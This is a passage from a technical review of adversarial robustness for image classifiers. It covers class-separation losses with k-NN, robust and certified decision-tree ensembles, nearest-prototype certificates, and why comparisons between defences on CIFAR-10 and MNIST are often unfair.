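In *ASK*, the separation term was designed for k-NN. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, added one mainly to improve the network itself, then checked k-NN as well. They had noticed that a successful attack moves an image's features in among those of the wrong class, even in adversarially trained networks. Their triplet loss compares an attacked image a with a clean image p of the same class and a clean image n of another:

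max{ D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α, 0 }

D is a distance based on the angle between two feature vectors, and α is the margin by which the wrong class should be farther away. The vectors' lengths don't affect the angle, so the network can't reduce this loss by making all its features larger.

The choice of the negative, n, matters because a random image of another class is usually so far away that the loss is already zero and the network learns nothing from it. Mao and colleagues therefore used the closest image of another class in the current batch. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with 20 random restarts, accuracy was 45.2% with plain adversarial training, 45.6% with the triplet loss and random negatives, and 50.0% with the triplet loss and the closest negatives. Nearly all the gain came from separating the attacked image from the closest negatives. Larger batches contain even closer negatives, but increasing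 the batch size helped only up to about 1,000 images.

*AGKD-BML* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea in two ways. It attacked an image towards its most confusing class, attacked an image of that class back towards the first image's class, and used the triplet loss to push the two attacked images apart. It also trained the network to rely on the same parts of the picture as a second network trained only on clean images. The same group's next paper, *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), instead split the features into parts that an attack changes and parts that it doesn't, and classified with the latter.

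The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The k-NN classifiers use k = 50 and the features just before the final layer.

| Training | Clean, softmax | PGD, k-NN | PGD, softmax | AutoAttack, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.2 | 47.5 | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| With triplet loss (Mao and colleagues) | 86.2 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| AGKD-BML, two-step training attack | 92.0 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 37.1 |
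| AGKD-BML, seven-step training attack | 86.3 | – | 57.3 | 50.6 |
| Robust features | 83.5 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 53.6 |

The second row is the clearest evidence that separation adds robustness. The triplet loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, by 3.4 points without lowering clean accuracy, and it raised k-NN accuracy under PGD by 4.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, k-NN gained only half a point.

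The two-step version of AGKD-BML, in the third row, had learned to resist PGD and looked far better than anything else in the table until AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 37.1%, below that of plain adversarial training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a two-step attack protects well against regular attacks such as PGD but less well against a diverse ensemble of attacks, and argue that this can still be useful when the defender knows which attack to expect. But both tests estimate the same quantity, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every allowed change, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

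It had also passed four standard checks for gradient masking. Many-step attacks were stronger than one-step attacks, accuracy fell as the attack budget grew, and both attacks transferred from another network and an attack that needs no gradients were weaker than direct gradient attacks. Mustafa and colleagues used several of the same checks for their separation loss.

This also makes the published breakdown of AGKD-BML hard to use. Accuracy under PGD was 60.5% with the two-way triplet loss alone, 65.9% with the attention term alone and 71.0% with both. The 71.0% comes from the two-step version, so there is no way to tell how much of each gain is real. The seven-step version did beat plain adversarial training by 6.6 points under AutoAttack, but the triplet loss was only one of several changes.

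The method in the last row had the best AutoAttack result, although its objective has no term for the distance between classes. Instead, it has a term that keeps the features of a clean image and its attacked copy close together, which limits how far the attack moves them. Wang and colleagues observed that the classes had moved closer together in two-dimensional plots of the features. This is weak evidence because such plots distort distances, but one would expect the opposite if separation were the main source of robustness. Their training attacks were also stronger than the baseline's, with budgets of up to 12/255 and up to 32 steps, which may itself explain part of the gain.

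Every network in the table was trained on attacked images, so the results show what the extra term adds to adversarial training but not whether it could replace it. Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST experiment comes closer to testing that, and adversarial training did better there.

### k-NN against softmax on the same features

With features from just before the final layer, k-NN and softmax had nearly the same accuracy under PGD. The largest difference on CIFAR-10 was 1.9 points, for plain adversarial training. On clean Tiny ImageNet images, k-NN was often less accurate than softmax (for example, 36.6% against 42.3%), perhaps because each class has only 500 stored images. The two later papers' conclusion that the robustness comes from the features and not from the classifier on top seems right for this layer.

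The agreement is less well established than three papers might suggest. Both later papers give k-NN figures for plain adversarial training and for the triplet loss that match Mao and colleagues' to within rounding, so all three probably report the same measurements. The attacks also appear to have targeted the network's own loss. An attack tailored to k-NN could lower the k-NN accuracies, as it did for the middle layers in *ASK*. There is also no evidence that k-NN would stay accurate if the network's features failed. The two-step version of AGKD-BML had 71.1% accuracy with k-NN under the same PGD attack that had overestimated the robustness of its softmax layer, and there is little reason to expect the k-NN figure to hold up better than the softmax figure under AutoAttack-style tests.

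### Removing the overlap with the nearest rival

Singh and colleagues also try to push an attacked image away from the nearest example of another class, but they use the network's class scores to do it. During training, their method finds the nearest such example in the batch and is meant to remove the part of the image's scores that points in that example's direction. They added this step to MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies.

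On CIFAR-10, the new method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from MART's 47.5% to 49.1%, and clean accuracy from 80.7% to 81.3%. Two other existing methods scored higher under AutoAttack, TRADES with 49.4% and squeeze training with 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, the new method was the best of those compared, at 26.3% against 25.1% for MART. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the gain over MART shrank to 0.2 points. All of these results are for softmax, so they are relevant to k-NN only if it inherits the network's robustness.

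It is also unclear that the gain comes from separating classes. Let z be the image's scores and z* the rival's. The published formula is

z − λ (z · z* / ‖z‖²) z

which subtracts a multiple of z itself. It makes all the scores smaller or larger together and can't turn them away from the rival. Take z = (3, 1) and z* = (1, 3), with λ = 1. The formula gives (1.2, 0.4), which shrinks the gap between the two scores from 2 to 0.8. Removing the rival's direction would mean subtracting a multiple of z*, which gives (2.4, −0.8) and widens the gap to 3.2.

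Singh and colleagues prove that their step lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, but the step also shrinks the margin between the scores by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius does not change. In their experiments λ was 0.001, which multiplies the scores in this example by 0.9994.

Measured class separation improved after training. For attacked images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 for badly mixed groups to 1 for well-separated ones, rose from −0.008 to 0.009. The ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 0.13 to 0.46. However, if the code follows the printed formula, the comparison with MART tests only a tiny rescaling of the scores during training, and the improvement of a point or two may come more from other differences between the training runs.

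## Do the same defences work for decision trees and prototype classifiers?

Decision trees and prototype classifiers usually work on the input features directly, with no encoder to amplify an attacker's change. This makes their robustness much easier to calculate, and the relationship between class separation and adversarial training easier to see.

### One feature near a threshold

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. The results determine which leaf an input reaches, and that leaf holds the output. Each test splits the input space at right angles to one axis, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box.

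If a decision tree splits a feature at 0.5 and an input's value is 0.49, a change of just over 0.01 sends the input down the other branch, possibly to a leaf with a different label. This can happen even if the input closely resembles its own class in every other feature.

For a single tree, the attacker can find the smallest attack by picking the nearest box with a different label, as in the region-based attack on 1-NN. But most practical models combine many trees. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, every tree outputs a number, and the sign of the total gives the label. With 1,000 trees of 16 leaves each, there are 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most of them require contradictory feature values.

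Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find adversarial examples for every tree ensemble unless P = NP. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all n clauses in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A or not B or C". For each clause, they build a small tree that outputs 1 if the input's features satisfy the clause and −n if they don't. The trees' outputs sum to n if every clause holds and to at most −1 otherwise, so even deciding whether the ensemble ever gives a positive output is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

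Finding the smallest attack is often easier for real ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each threshold and constraints that keep the variables consistent, and a standard solver found the smallest attack exactly. They compared seven models on MNIST twos and sixes. Boosted trees and random forests misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images, but were the easiest to fool under every norm tested. The neural network and one other model were tested only with heuristic attacks, which may have overstated their robustness, but the trees were also easier to fool than linear models tested with exact attacks.

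Kantchelian and colleagues then added attacked copies of the training images to the data. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, they changed up to 28 pixels in every image and trained the next tree on the originals and the copies together. An attacker then had to change more pixels than before to fool the ensemble, but the changes needed were smaller when measured by L1 (the sum of the changes), L2 and L-infinity.

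### Choosing splits by their worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, put the attack inside the tree-building algorithm instead. An ordinary algorithm tries many features and thresholds, scores each split by how well it sorts the classes, and keeps the best. Robust splitting lets an attacker move the training points before scoring the split:

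choose feature j and threshold η to maximise [ min over ‖vᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of score(j, η; points xᵢ + vᵢ) ]

Only points within ε of the threshold can cross it. Suppose a split puts five points of class A on the left and five of class B on the right, with two points of each class within ε of the threshold. For simplicity, let the score be the number of points on the correct side.

| Attacker's move | Left side | Right side | Score |
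|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 A | 5 B | 10 |
| All four nearby points go right | 3 A | 2 A, 5 B | 8 |
| All four go left | 5 A, 2 B | 3 B | 8 |
| Nearby points swap sides | 3 A, 2 B | 2 A, 3 B | 6 |

A split on another feature might get only 7 points right but have no points within ε of its threshold. An ordinary algorithm chooses the split that gets 10 right, but robust splitting chooses the one that gets 7 right, because the other gets only 6 right in the worst case.

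Finding the worst move is NP-hard in general for the scores that real algorithms use, so for boosted trees Chen and colleagues check only the four moves in the table. This is fast but can miss a worse move, so it gives no guarantee.

On MNIST twos and sixes, robust splitting raised the average L-infinity change that an exact attack needed from 0.064 to 0.315, while clean accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. A black-box attack had given averages of 0.168 and 0.406, which greatly overstated the ordinary trees' robustness and so understated the improvement. Clean accuracy fell more on cod-rna, a data set of RNA sequences, from 96.5% to 88.0%, while the average change needed rose from 0.034 to 0.054.

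Robust splitting adds no copies to the data and shapes every tree from the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why it succeeded where Kantchelian and colleagues' method failed. Copies made late in boosting affect only the later trees, and the fragile early trees stay in the ensemble.

### Certified boosting

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to compute the exact worst case for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single question. The output of such an ensemble is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change each feature independently, so the worst case for the ensemble is the sum of the worst cases for each feature.

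For deeper trees, which mix features, the method adds up each tree's own worst case. The sum is a safe bound but can be too pessimistic. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5 and the budget is 0.1. One tree outputs −1 if the feature is above 0.55 and 2 otherwise, and another outputs −1 if it is below 0.45 and 2 otherwise. No single change can trigger both −1s, so the true minimum is 1 and the positive label is safe. The bound is −2, so the method can't certify the input.

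Each new tree is the one that most reduces the training loss calculated from this bound. The table compares the resulting ensembles with three others on two-class problems, including pairs of traffic signs. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, measured with an exact solver.

| Data set | Budget | Ordinary | With attacked copies | Robust splitting | Certified boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
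| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 62.4 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| MNIST 1 v 5 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| MNIST 2 v 6 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Sandals v sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| Speed limit 100 v roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 95.3 |
| Speed limit 30 v 70 | 8/255 | 68.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 79.1 |

Certified boosting did best on all eight data sets. Its clean accuracy ranged from 4.6 points below that of ordinary boosting to 0.4 points above it. Although the bound was pessimistic in the example, it came within half a point of the exact robust accuracy for these ensembles, probably because training had favoured trees for which the bound is tight.

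Attacked copies also improved robustness here, on seven of the eight data sets. On MNIST twos and sixes, where Kantchelian and colleagues' copies had reduced robustness under L-infinity, Andriushchenko and Hein's copies raised robust accuracy from 10.4% to 84.9%. Andriushchenko and Hein made theirs with L-infinity attacks, the same kind as in the test, so the earlier failure was probably due more to the choice of norm than to the use of attacked copies.

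The thresholds help explain the remaining gap. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel above 0.3 or a white one below 0.7. Certified boosting put nearly all its thresholds between those values. Ordinary boosting and boosting with attacked copies often put them close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change to a pixel can cross them.

### Robust trees since 2019

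Later work has mostly tried to improve robust trees or train them faster. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees*, by Vos and Verwer, trains a single tree without an attack step. An input is vulnerable exactly when the attacker can move it to a leaf with the wrong label, so a solver can directly minimise the number of vulnerable training points. *Treant* (2019) chooses each split's outputs and the worst attack on them together. Groot, the method from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), makes robust splitting faster and lets the user set the share of malicious points that move. In malware detection, for example, only some authors will rewrite their code to evade the classifier.

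Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several of these methods on six data sets, including credit, malware and fraud records. For each data set, they chose an attack budget that reduced an ordinary random forest's accuracy by about 10%. Random forests that used either Groot or Chen and colleagues' splits had the best clean and robust accuracy for their training time. Treant often couldn't finish within 48 hours on the larger data sets.

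Verification is now the harder part. Gerlach and colleagues found that forests from the methods that performed well and trained quickly typically took a long time to verify, and that verification time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that certified methods often scale poorly to large tables with mixed kinds of features. Mixed features also make the budget questionable. Gerlach and colleagues numbered the categories in order, which arbitrarily makes some pairs of categories look closer than others.

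### Prototypes and an immediate certificate

A nearest-prototype classifier is 1-NN with a few learned reference points per class in place of the stored data. It isn't strictly non-parametric, because the number of prototypes is fixed, but the geometry is the same. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) moves the prototypes to minimise the average of

(d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

where d₊ is the distance from a training input to the nearest prototype of its own class and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class.

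The margin bound for 1-NN also applies to prototype classifiers, so a correctly labelled input is safe against any change smaller than (d₋ − d₊)/2. The classifier has already calculated both distances, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves the bound for a broad class of distance measures. Its classifier certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in about 15 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an input, needed about as long for one image.

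They also trained prototypes with robust soft learning vector quantization (RSLVQ), which uses a softmax and cross-entropy, as in an ordinary neural network. The table compares both methods with Andriushchenko and Hein's trees and with a network trained by interval bound propagation, which passes whole ranges of inputs through the network and trains on the worst outputs. The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns.

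| Data set and L-infinity budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | GLVQ | 96.3% | 79.4% | 83.6% |
| | RSLVQ | 98.3% | – | 0.0% |
| | Certified trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 98.3% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | GLVQ | 40.7% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| | RSLVQ | 45.3% | – | 1.0% |
| | Certified trees | 41.5% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
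| | Network, interval bounds | 49.5% | 32.0% | 34.8% |

GLVQ used L-infinity distance in these tests, so its certificate applies directly to the L-infinity budgets. Although GLVQ and RSLVQ both learn their prototypes, GLVQ kept most of its accuracy on MNIST and RSLVQ lost all of it. Learning prototypes is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust, and the training loss also has to favour a large margin.

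On CIFAR-10, every classifier in the table falls well short of adversarially trained networks. In the comparison by Wang, Deng and colleagues, a plain adversarially trained network had 86% clean accuracy and 44% under AutoAttack. That 44% is an upper limit, whereas the trees' 25.3% is exact. The trees' low score therefore can't be due to loose certificates, and arises because comparing individual pixels is a poor way to recognise photographs.

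### A sharper certificate

Half the gap between the two distances can be a very pessimistic bound, as with 1-NN. If the nearest right and wrong prototypes are 8 and 9 away from an image but only 5 from each other, half the gap is 0.5, but the wall between them is 1.7 away. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) used these wall distances and accounted for the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Where the bound wasn't already exact, they solved the same kind of convex problem as for 1-NN. At an L2 budget of 1.58 on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% accuracy for a GLVQ classifier, while the exact figure for GLVQ was 67.1%.

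Voráček and Hein then trained prototypes to maximise the sharper bound, capped so that a few very safe images couldn't dominate. At the same budget, the true robust accuracy of each of the three networks lies somewhere within a range.

| MNIST classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN on all training images | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Prototypes trained on the sharper bound | 97.3% | 73.0% |
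| Network, GloRob | 97.0% | 62.8–81.9% |
| Network, OrthConv | 98.1% | 61.0–75.5% |
| Network, LocLip | 96.3% | 55.8–78.2% |

The 4,000 learned prototypes were far more robust than 1-NN with all 60,000 training images, probably because a single odd image can no longer pull the boundary towards itself. They also had the best guarantee of any deterministic method in the comparison, though any of the three networks might actually be more robust. Under L-infinity, the networks were clearly ahead. At a budget of 0.3, the best network had 93.1% certified accuracy, compared with 78.7% for Voráček and Hein's L-infinity prototypes.

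### When separation and attack training coincide

Pruning and GLVQ work by enlarging distances between classes, without simulating an attack. Training on attacked copies, robust splitting and certified boosting all optimise against the attack, and none has a term for class distance. Voráček and Hein's training combines the two approaches, because it maximises a robustness radius calculated from distances to prototypes.

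The difference between class separation and adversarial training matters less here than for neural networks. These classifiers have no encoder to amplify the attacker's change, so a wider margin directly increases the guaranteed radius. Training against the attack also tends to move the boundary into the gap between classes, as certified boosting did with its pixel thresholds. Saralajew and colleagues found that the GLVQ loss, which doesn't include an attack budget, often gave better certified accuracy than a loss designed for a particular budget.

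As with 1-NN, the two no longer go together once the classifier learns its distance measure. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, found that GLVQ was robust without special training, but a version with a learned matrix was consistently the most fragile model they tested. That version still has a certificate, but only for changes measured in the learned distance.

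### Prototypes on top of a network

Voráček and Hein tried to overcome the weakness of pixel distances on CIFAR-10 by using LPIPS, a distance between the features of a fixed neural network that matches human judgements of similarity better. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy under attacks measured in LPIPS was 40.5%. An adversarially trained network from earlier work had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under LPIPS attacks. But the LPIPS guarantee was of little use against ordinary L-infinity attacks, which reduced the prototypes' accuracy to 23% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255.

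In November 2026, Khan and colleagues tested whether limiting the encoder's stretch with their penalty on noisy copies, described earlier, closes this gap. They froze each encoder and compared three classifiers on the same features: GLVQ with one prototype per class, a linear layer, and a linear support vector machine. On MNIST, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, while accuracy fell to nearly zero for every classifier without the penalty.

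The benefit was much smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.194 to fool GLVQ, with or without the penalty. The same kind of attack needed at least 0.63 to fool Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, although the networks and settings differ. On Imagenette, the penalty raised the average change only from 0.387 to 0.414, within the variation between runs, and cut GLVQ's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 67.2%. Khan and colleagues didn't include an adversarially trained encoder, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the penalty is a good substitute for one.

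## Why is it hard to compare the defences fairly?

Khan and colleagues did not test the one encoder that would have resolved the comparison, and such gaps are common. Researchers usually test a defence with their own attack, budget and score, against whichever baselines they have, so readers can rarely rank results from different papers. Even in the most direct comparison so far, between 1-NN and adversarially trained networks, the winner depends on how the results are scored.

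### Undefended 1-NN against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss compared adversarial training with no defence. Their undefended classifier was plain 1-NN on raw pixels, which is robust only to the extent that the classes are already separated. Their adversarially trained classifier was an 18-layer residual network trained with TRADES. They made 45 two-class problems from each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one for every pair of classes, for a total of 135.

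The L-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the other two datasets. The L2 budget was the length of a change that moves every pixel by that full amount, which is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on the others. Two versions of TRADES were trained on L-infinity attacks, one with its recommended settings and one with settings tuned separately for each problem. A third version was trained on attacks in both norms. The table gives average accuracy on test images, in per cent.

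| Data set | Classifier | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Average of the two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-NN | 75.1 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| | TRADES, recommended | 95.2 | 58.5 | 14.1 | 36.3 |
| | TRADES, tuned | 92.7 | 73.4 | 27.9 | 50.6 |
| | TRADES, both norms | 94.4 | 72.6 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 82.4 |
| | TRADES, recommended | 99.8 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 44.5 |
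| | TRADES, tuned | 99.9 | 97.1 | 0.7 | 48.9 |
| | TRADES, both norms | 99.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| | TRADES, recommended | 96.9 | 64.6 | 0.1 | 32.3 |
| | TRADES, tuned | 97.0 | 79.1 | 2.1 | 40.6 |
| | TRADES, both norms | 99.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Tuned TRADES did best on all three data sets under L-infinity attacks, but 1-NN did best on all three under L2 attacks. Its margins under L2 were large enough to give it the best average as well.

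Hagai and Weiss then compared 1-NN with all 69 CIFAR-10 networks available from the L-infinity leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). 1-NN beat almost all of them under L2 attacks, and under L-infinity attacks on the training images. Hagai and Weiss report no such result for L-infinity attacks on test images, the case the networks' designers had aimed for. They conclude that adversarial training still gives less robustness than 1-NN, but they don't recommend 1-NN on pixels for real use because its clean accuracy is too low.

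### Which choices decide the winner?

The L2 budget that Hagai and Weiss chose lets the L2 attacker make every change that the L-infinity attacker can. An attacker who can use either norm therefore never needs L-infinity, and robust accuracy against both together is the same as robust accuracy under L2. Averaging the two columns counts the easier L-infinity test a second time. On CIFAR-10, averaging cuts 1-NN's lead over tuned TRADES from 25 points under L2 to 5, so 1-NN's win there is explained by the L2 budget rather than the averaging.

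The leaderboard's own L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of 1.74. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) provides a way to judge whether a budget is large. The method pairs images from two opposite classes that lie within 2ε of each other, using each image at most once. If there are 500 such pairs among 2,000 images per class, every classifier has an error of at least 500/4,000, or 12.5%, by the same matching limit that applies to pruning.

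Bhagoji and colleagues also adversarially trained networks on one pair of classes from each data set, at increasing L2 budgets. Training stopped converging beyond 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Hagai and Weiss's L2 budgets are all higher, and their MNIST budget of 8.4 is more than twice as high. That may be why the version of TRADES trained on both norms collapsed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even under L-infinity attacks. A budget of 8.4 is also enough to switch 70 pixels between black and white (8.4² ≈ 70.6), and many handwritten 1s have less ink than that. Hagai and Weiss looked at attacked CIFAR-10 images to check that the category hadn't changed, but they describe no such check for the other two data sets.

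On CIFAR-10, however, the bound partly supports them. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between their adversarially trained networks' error and the smallest possible error grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a much more robust classifier to exist than the ones adversarial training produced.

Two-class problems make weak classifiers look better than they are. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 50% on a balanced two-class problem, at any budget and in any norm. On CIFAR-10, that score would beat every version of TRADES under L2 and be within a point of the best version's average. 1-NN's 53.0% is only three points better. Hagai and Weiss also tested ordinary networks without adversarial training. A network trained for only 20 epochs had 74.3% clean accuracy and 53.2% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, whereas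 a fully trained one had 32.5% under attack. Ordinary ten-class networks usually have almost no accuracy left at this budget. The half-trained network probably looks robust because it gives many images the same label regardless of small changes.

Having fewer classes also makes 1-NN itself more robust. In exact tests on MNIST, Wang and colleagues found an average L2 radius of 1.49 with all ten digits and at least 2.27 with only zeros and eights.

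Robust accuracy on the training images is also a doubtful basis for comparison. On CIFAR-10, 1-NN had 100% robust accuracy on these images in both norms, but lost 47 points under L2 and 41 under L-infinity on test images. Tuned TRADES lost less than two points in either norm. For 1-NN, robust accuracy on the training images measures the distance between classes and predicts very little about robust accuracy on new images. Removing each image from the stored data before testing on it would make the comparison more meaningful.

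### The MNIST figures

A more basic problem is that at least one of the table's robust accuracies for 1-NN on MNIST must be wrong. The table gives 85.4% under L2 and 79.4% under L-infinity. But the L2 attacker can do everything the L-infinity attacker can, so accuracy on the same images can't be higher under L2. Different samples of test images couldn't plausibly explain a six-point gap across 45 problems.

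The L2 figure is more likely. Wang and colleagues put the average radius of 1-NN on zeros and eights at no more than 2.49. With that average, at most 30% (2.49/8.4) of the correctly labelled images can have a radius of 8.4 or more. Sitawarin and Wagner's exact attack gives nearly the same limit for threes and fives. Hagai and Weiss published only the average over all 45 pairs of digits, but there is no obvious reason for those two pairs to be so far below the rest.

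Hagai and Weiss's Fashion-MNIST results pass the consistency check between norms, but they look high. They report 72.7% accuracy with two classes when each pixel can change by 0.3, while Wang and colleagues found that 1-NN kept only about 22% with all ten classes when each pixel could change by 0.1. Two-class problems are easier, but probably not by that much. The CIFAR-10 figures show no such conflict and are the ones worth debating.

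### Attacks of unequal strength

Hagai and Weiss calculated 1-NN's robust accuracy exactly, but had to estimate the networks' by attacking them, mostly with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets step sizes automatically. The networks' figures are therefore upper limits on their true robust accuracy. This favours the networks, so it can't explain 1-NN's win under L2 on CIFAR-10, but it might explain part of tuned TRADES's 15-point lead under L-infinity.

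With more neighbours, or with an encoder, the imbalance is usually reversed. Researchers have excellent attacks for softmax networks but weaker ones for k-NN, so k-NN looks more robust than it is. For example, fooling Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 defence on CIFAR-10 seemed to take twice as large a change as fooling an adversarially trained network. On the page for their code, *Adversarial Examples on KNN (and its neural network friends)*, they now describe the 2019 paper's code as deprecated and its empirical results as inaccurate, because their later attack succeeds with smaller changes. They also say the defence offers no significant improvement over adversarial training, except perhaps in clean accuracy.

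An attack can also be weak because it was made for a different model. *DEEPSEC*, a 2019 platform for comparing defences, tested each defence with adversarial examples made for undefended networks. Carlini (2019) objected to this in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, and also to scoring each defence by its average accuracy across attacks instead of its accuracy under the most effective one. A defence with 90% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another averages 50%, but a real attacker would choose the second attack.

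### Different rulers, different ingredients

Yang and colleagues pruned MNIST with r = 0.3, and Hagai and Weiss let an attacker move each MNIST pixel by 0.3. The two numbers are unrelated, because Yang and colleagues first compressed each image to 25 features by principal component analysis. Each such feature is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, and the squares of its weights add up to 1. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the most damaging direction, the feature changes by

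ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|) ≤ ε√784 = 28ε

A change of 0.01 per pixel could therefore move a feature by as much as 0.28, before any rescaling. Other changes to the pixels might not move any of the 25 features. No fixed rate converts one budget into the other, so the two classifiers can only be compared by attacking both through the pixels. The same applies to distances between latent representations and to LPIPS. Voráček and Hein's prototypes did well under LPIPS, but ordinary pixel attacks reduced their accuracy to zero.

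Tuning can matter as much as the choice of defence. With its recommended settings, TRADES tied with 1-NN on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, at 58.5% against 58.8%. Hagai and Weiss tried up to 600 combinations of settings for each problem and kept the one with the highest L-infinity robust accuracy, which raised the average to 73.4%. One run took about two hours, so 600 runs would take one graphics card 52 days. Building the search index for 1-NN took a third of a second. Whether the tuned or untuned figure is the fair one depends on how much computing time the defender has.

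Studies of k-NN on encoders differ in almost everything else too, including the network, the layer, k (anything from 1 to 75) and the number of stored images. Many of them also test separation only as an addition to adversarial training. Singh and colleagues, for example, remove class overlap as part of adversarial training, so we can't tell from their results what removing overlap would do on its own.

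Testing methods in the same way can change the conclusions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, found that methods for training networks to withstand random changes to the input had been tested in ways that weren't comparable. They trained 229 models with 13 methods, across 7 data sets and 10 network designs, and applied the same measurements to each. In most cases adversarial training did better against random changes than the methods designed for that purpose, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy.

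### How the score can reverse a ranking

Suppose classifier P labels 95% of test inputs correctly and has a robustness radius of 0.1 at each of them. Classifier Q labels only 60% correctly, but with a radius of 0.3.

| Score | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 60% | P |
| Mean radius, correct inputs only | 0.1 | 0.3 | Q |
| Mean radius, mistakes counted as zero | 0.095 | 0.18 | Q |
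| Robust accuracy at 0.08 | 95% | 60% | P |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 0% | 60% | Q |

These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. The mean radius counts the step from 0.1 to 0.3 as an improvement even if no attacker can make changes larger than 0.08. Robust accuracy at one budget does not measure how far inside or outside the limit each input lies. A paper that reports only one row can therefore make either classifier look better, depending on which row it chooses.

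*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes both kinds of score as common and mentions the median radius as another option. The median can disagree with the mean. If Q's accuracy fell to 45%, its mean radius with mistakes counted as zero would be 0.135, still above P's 0.095, but its median would be zero.

The ranking of real classifiers can also change with the budget. On MNIST, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) compared Binary ABS with a network from Madry and colleagues that was trained for an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The Madry network did better at a budget of 0.3, but Binary ABS did better at 0.35.

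Plotting robust accuracy against the budget avoids having to choose. P's curve stays at 95% up to 0.1 and then drops to zero, while Q's stays at 60% up to 0.3. As with Yang and colleagues' curves, the area under each curve is a mean radius, here with mistakes counted as zero. A reader can therefore work out every score in the table from the curves, and one who knows the likely attacker can pick the relevant budget.

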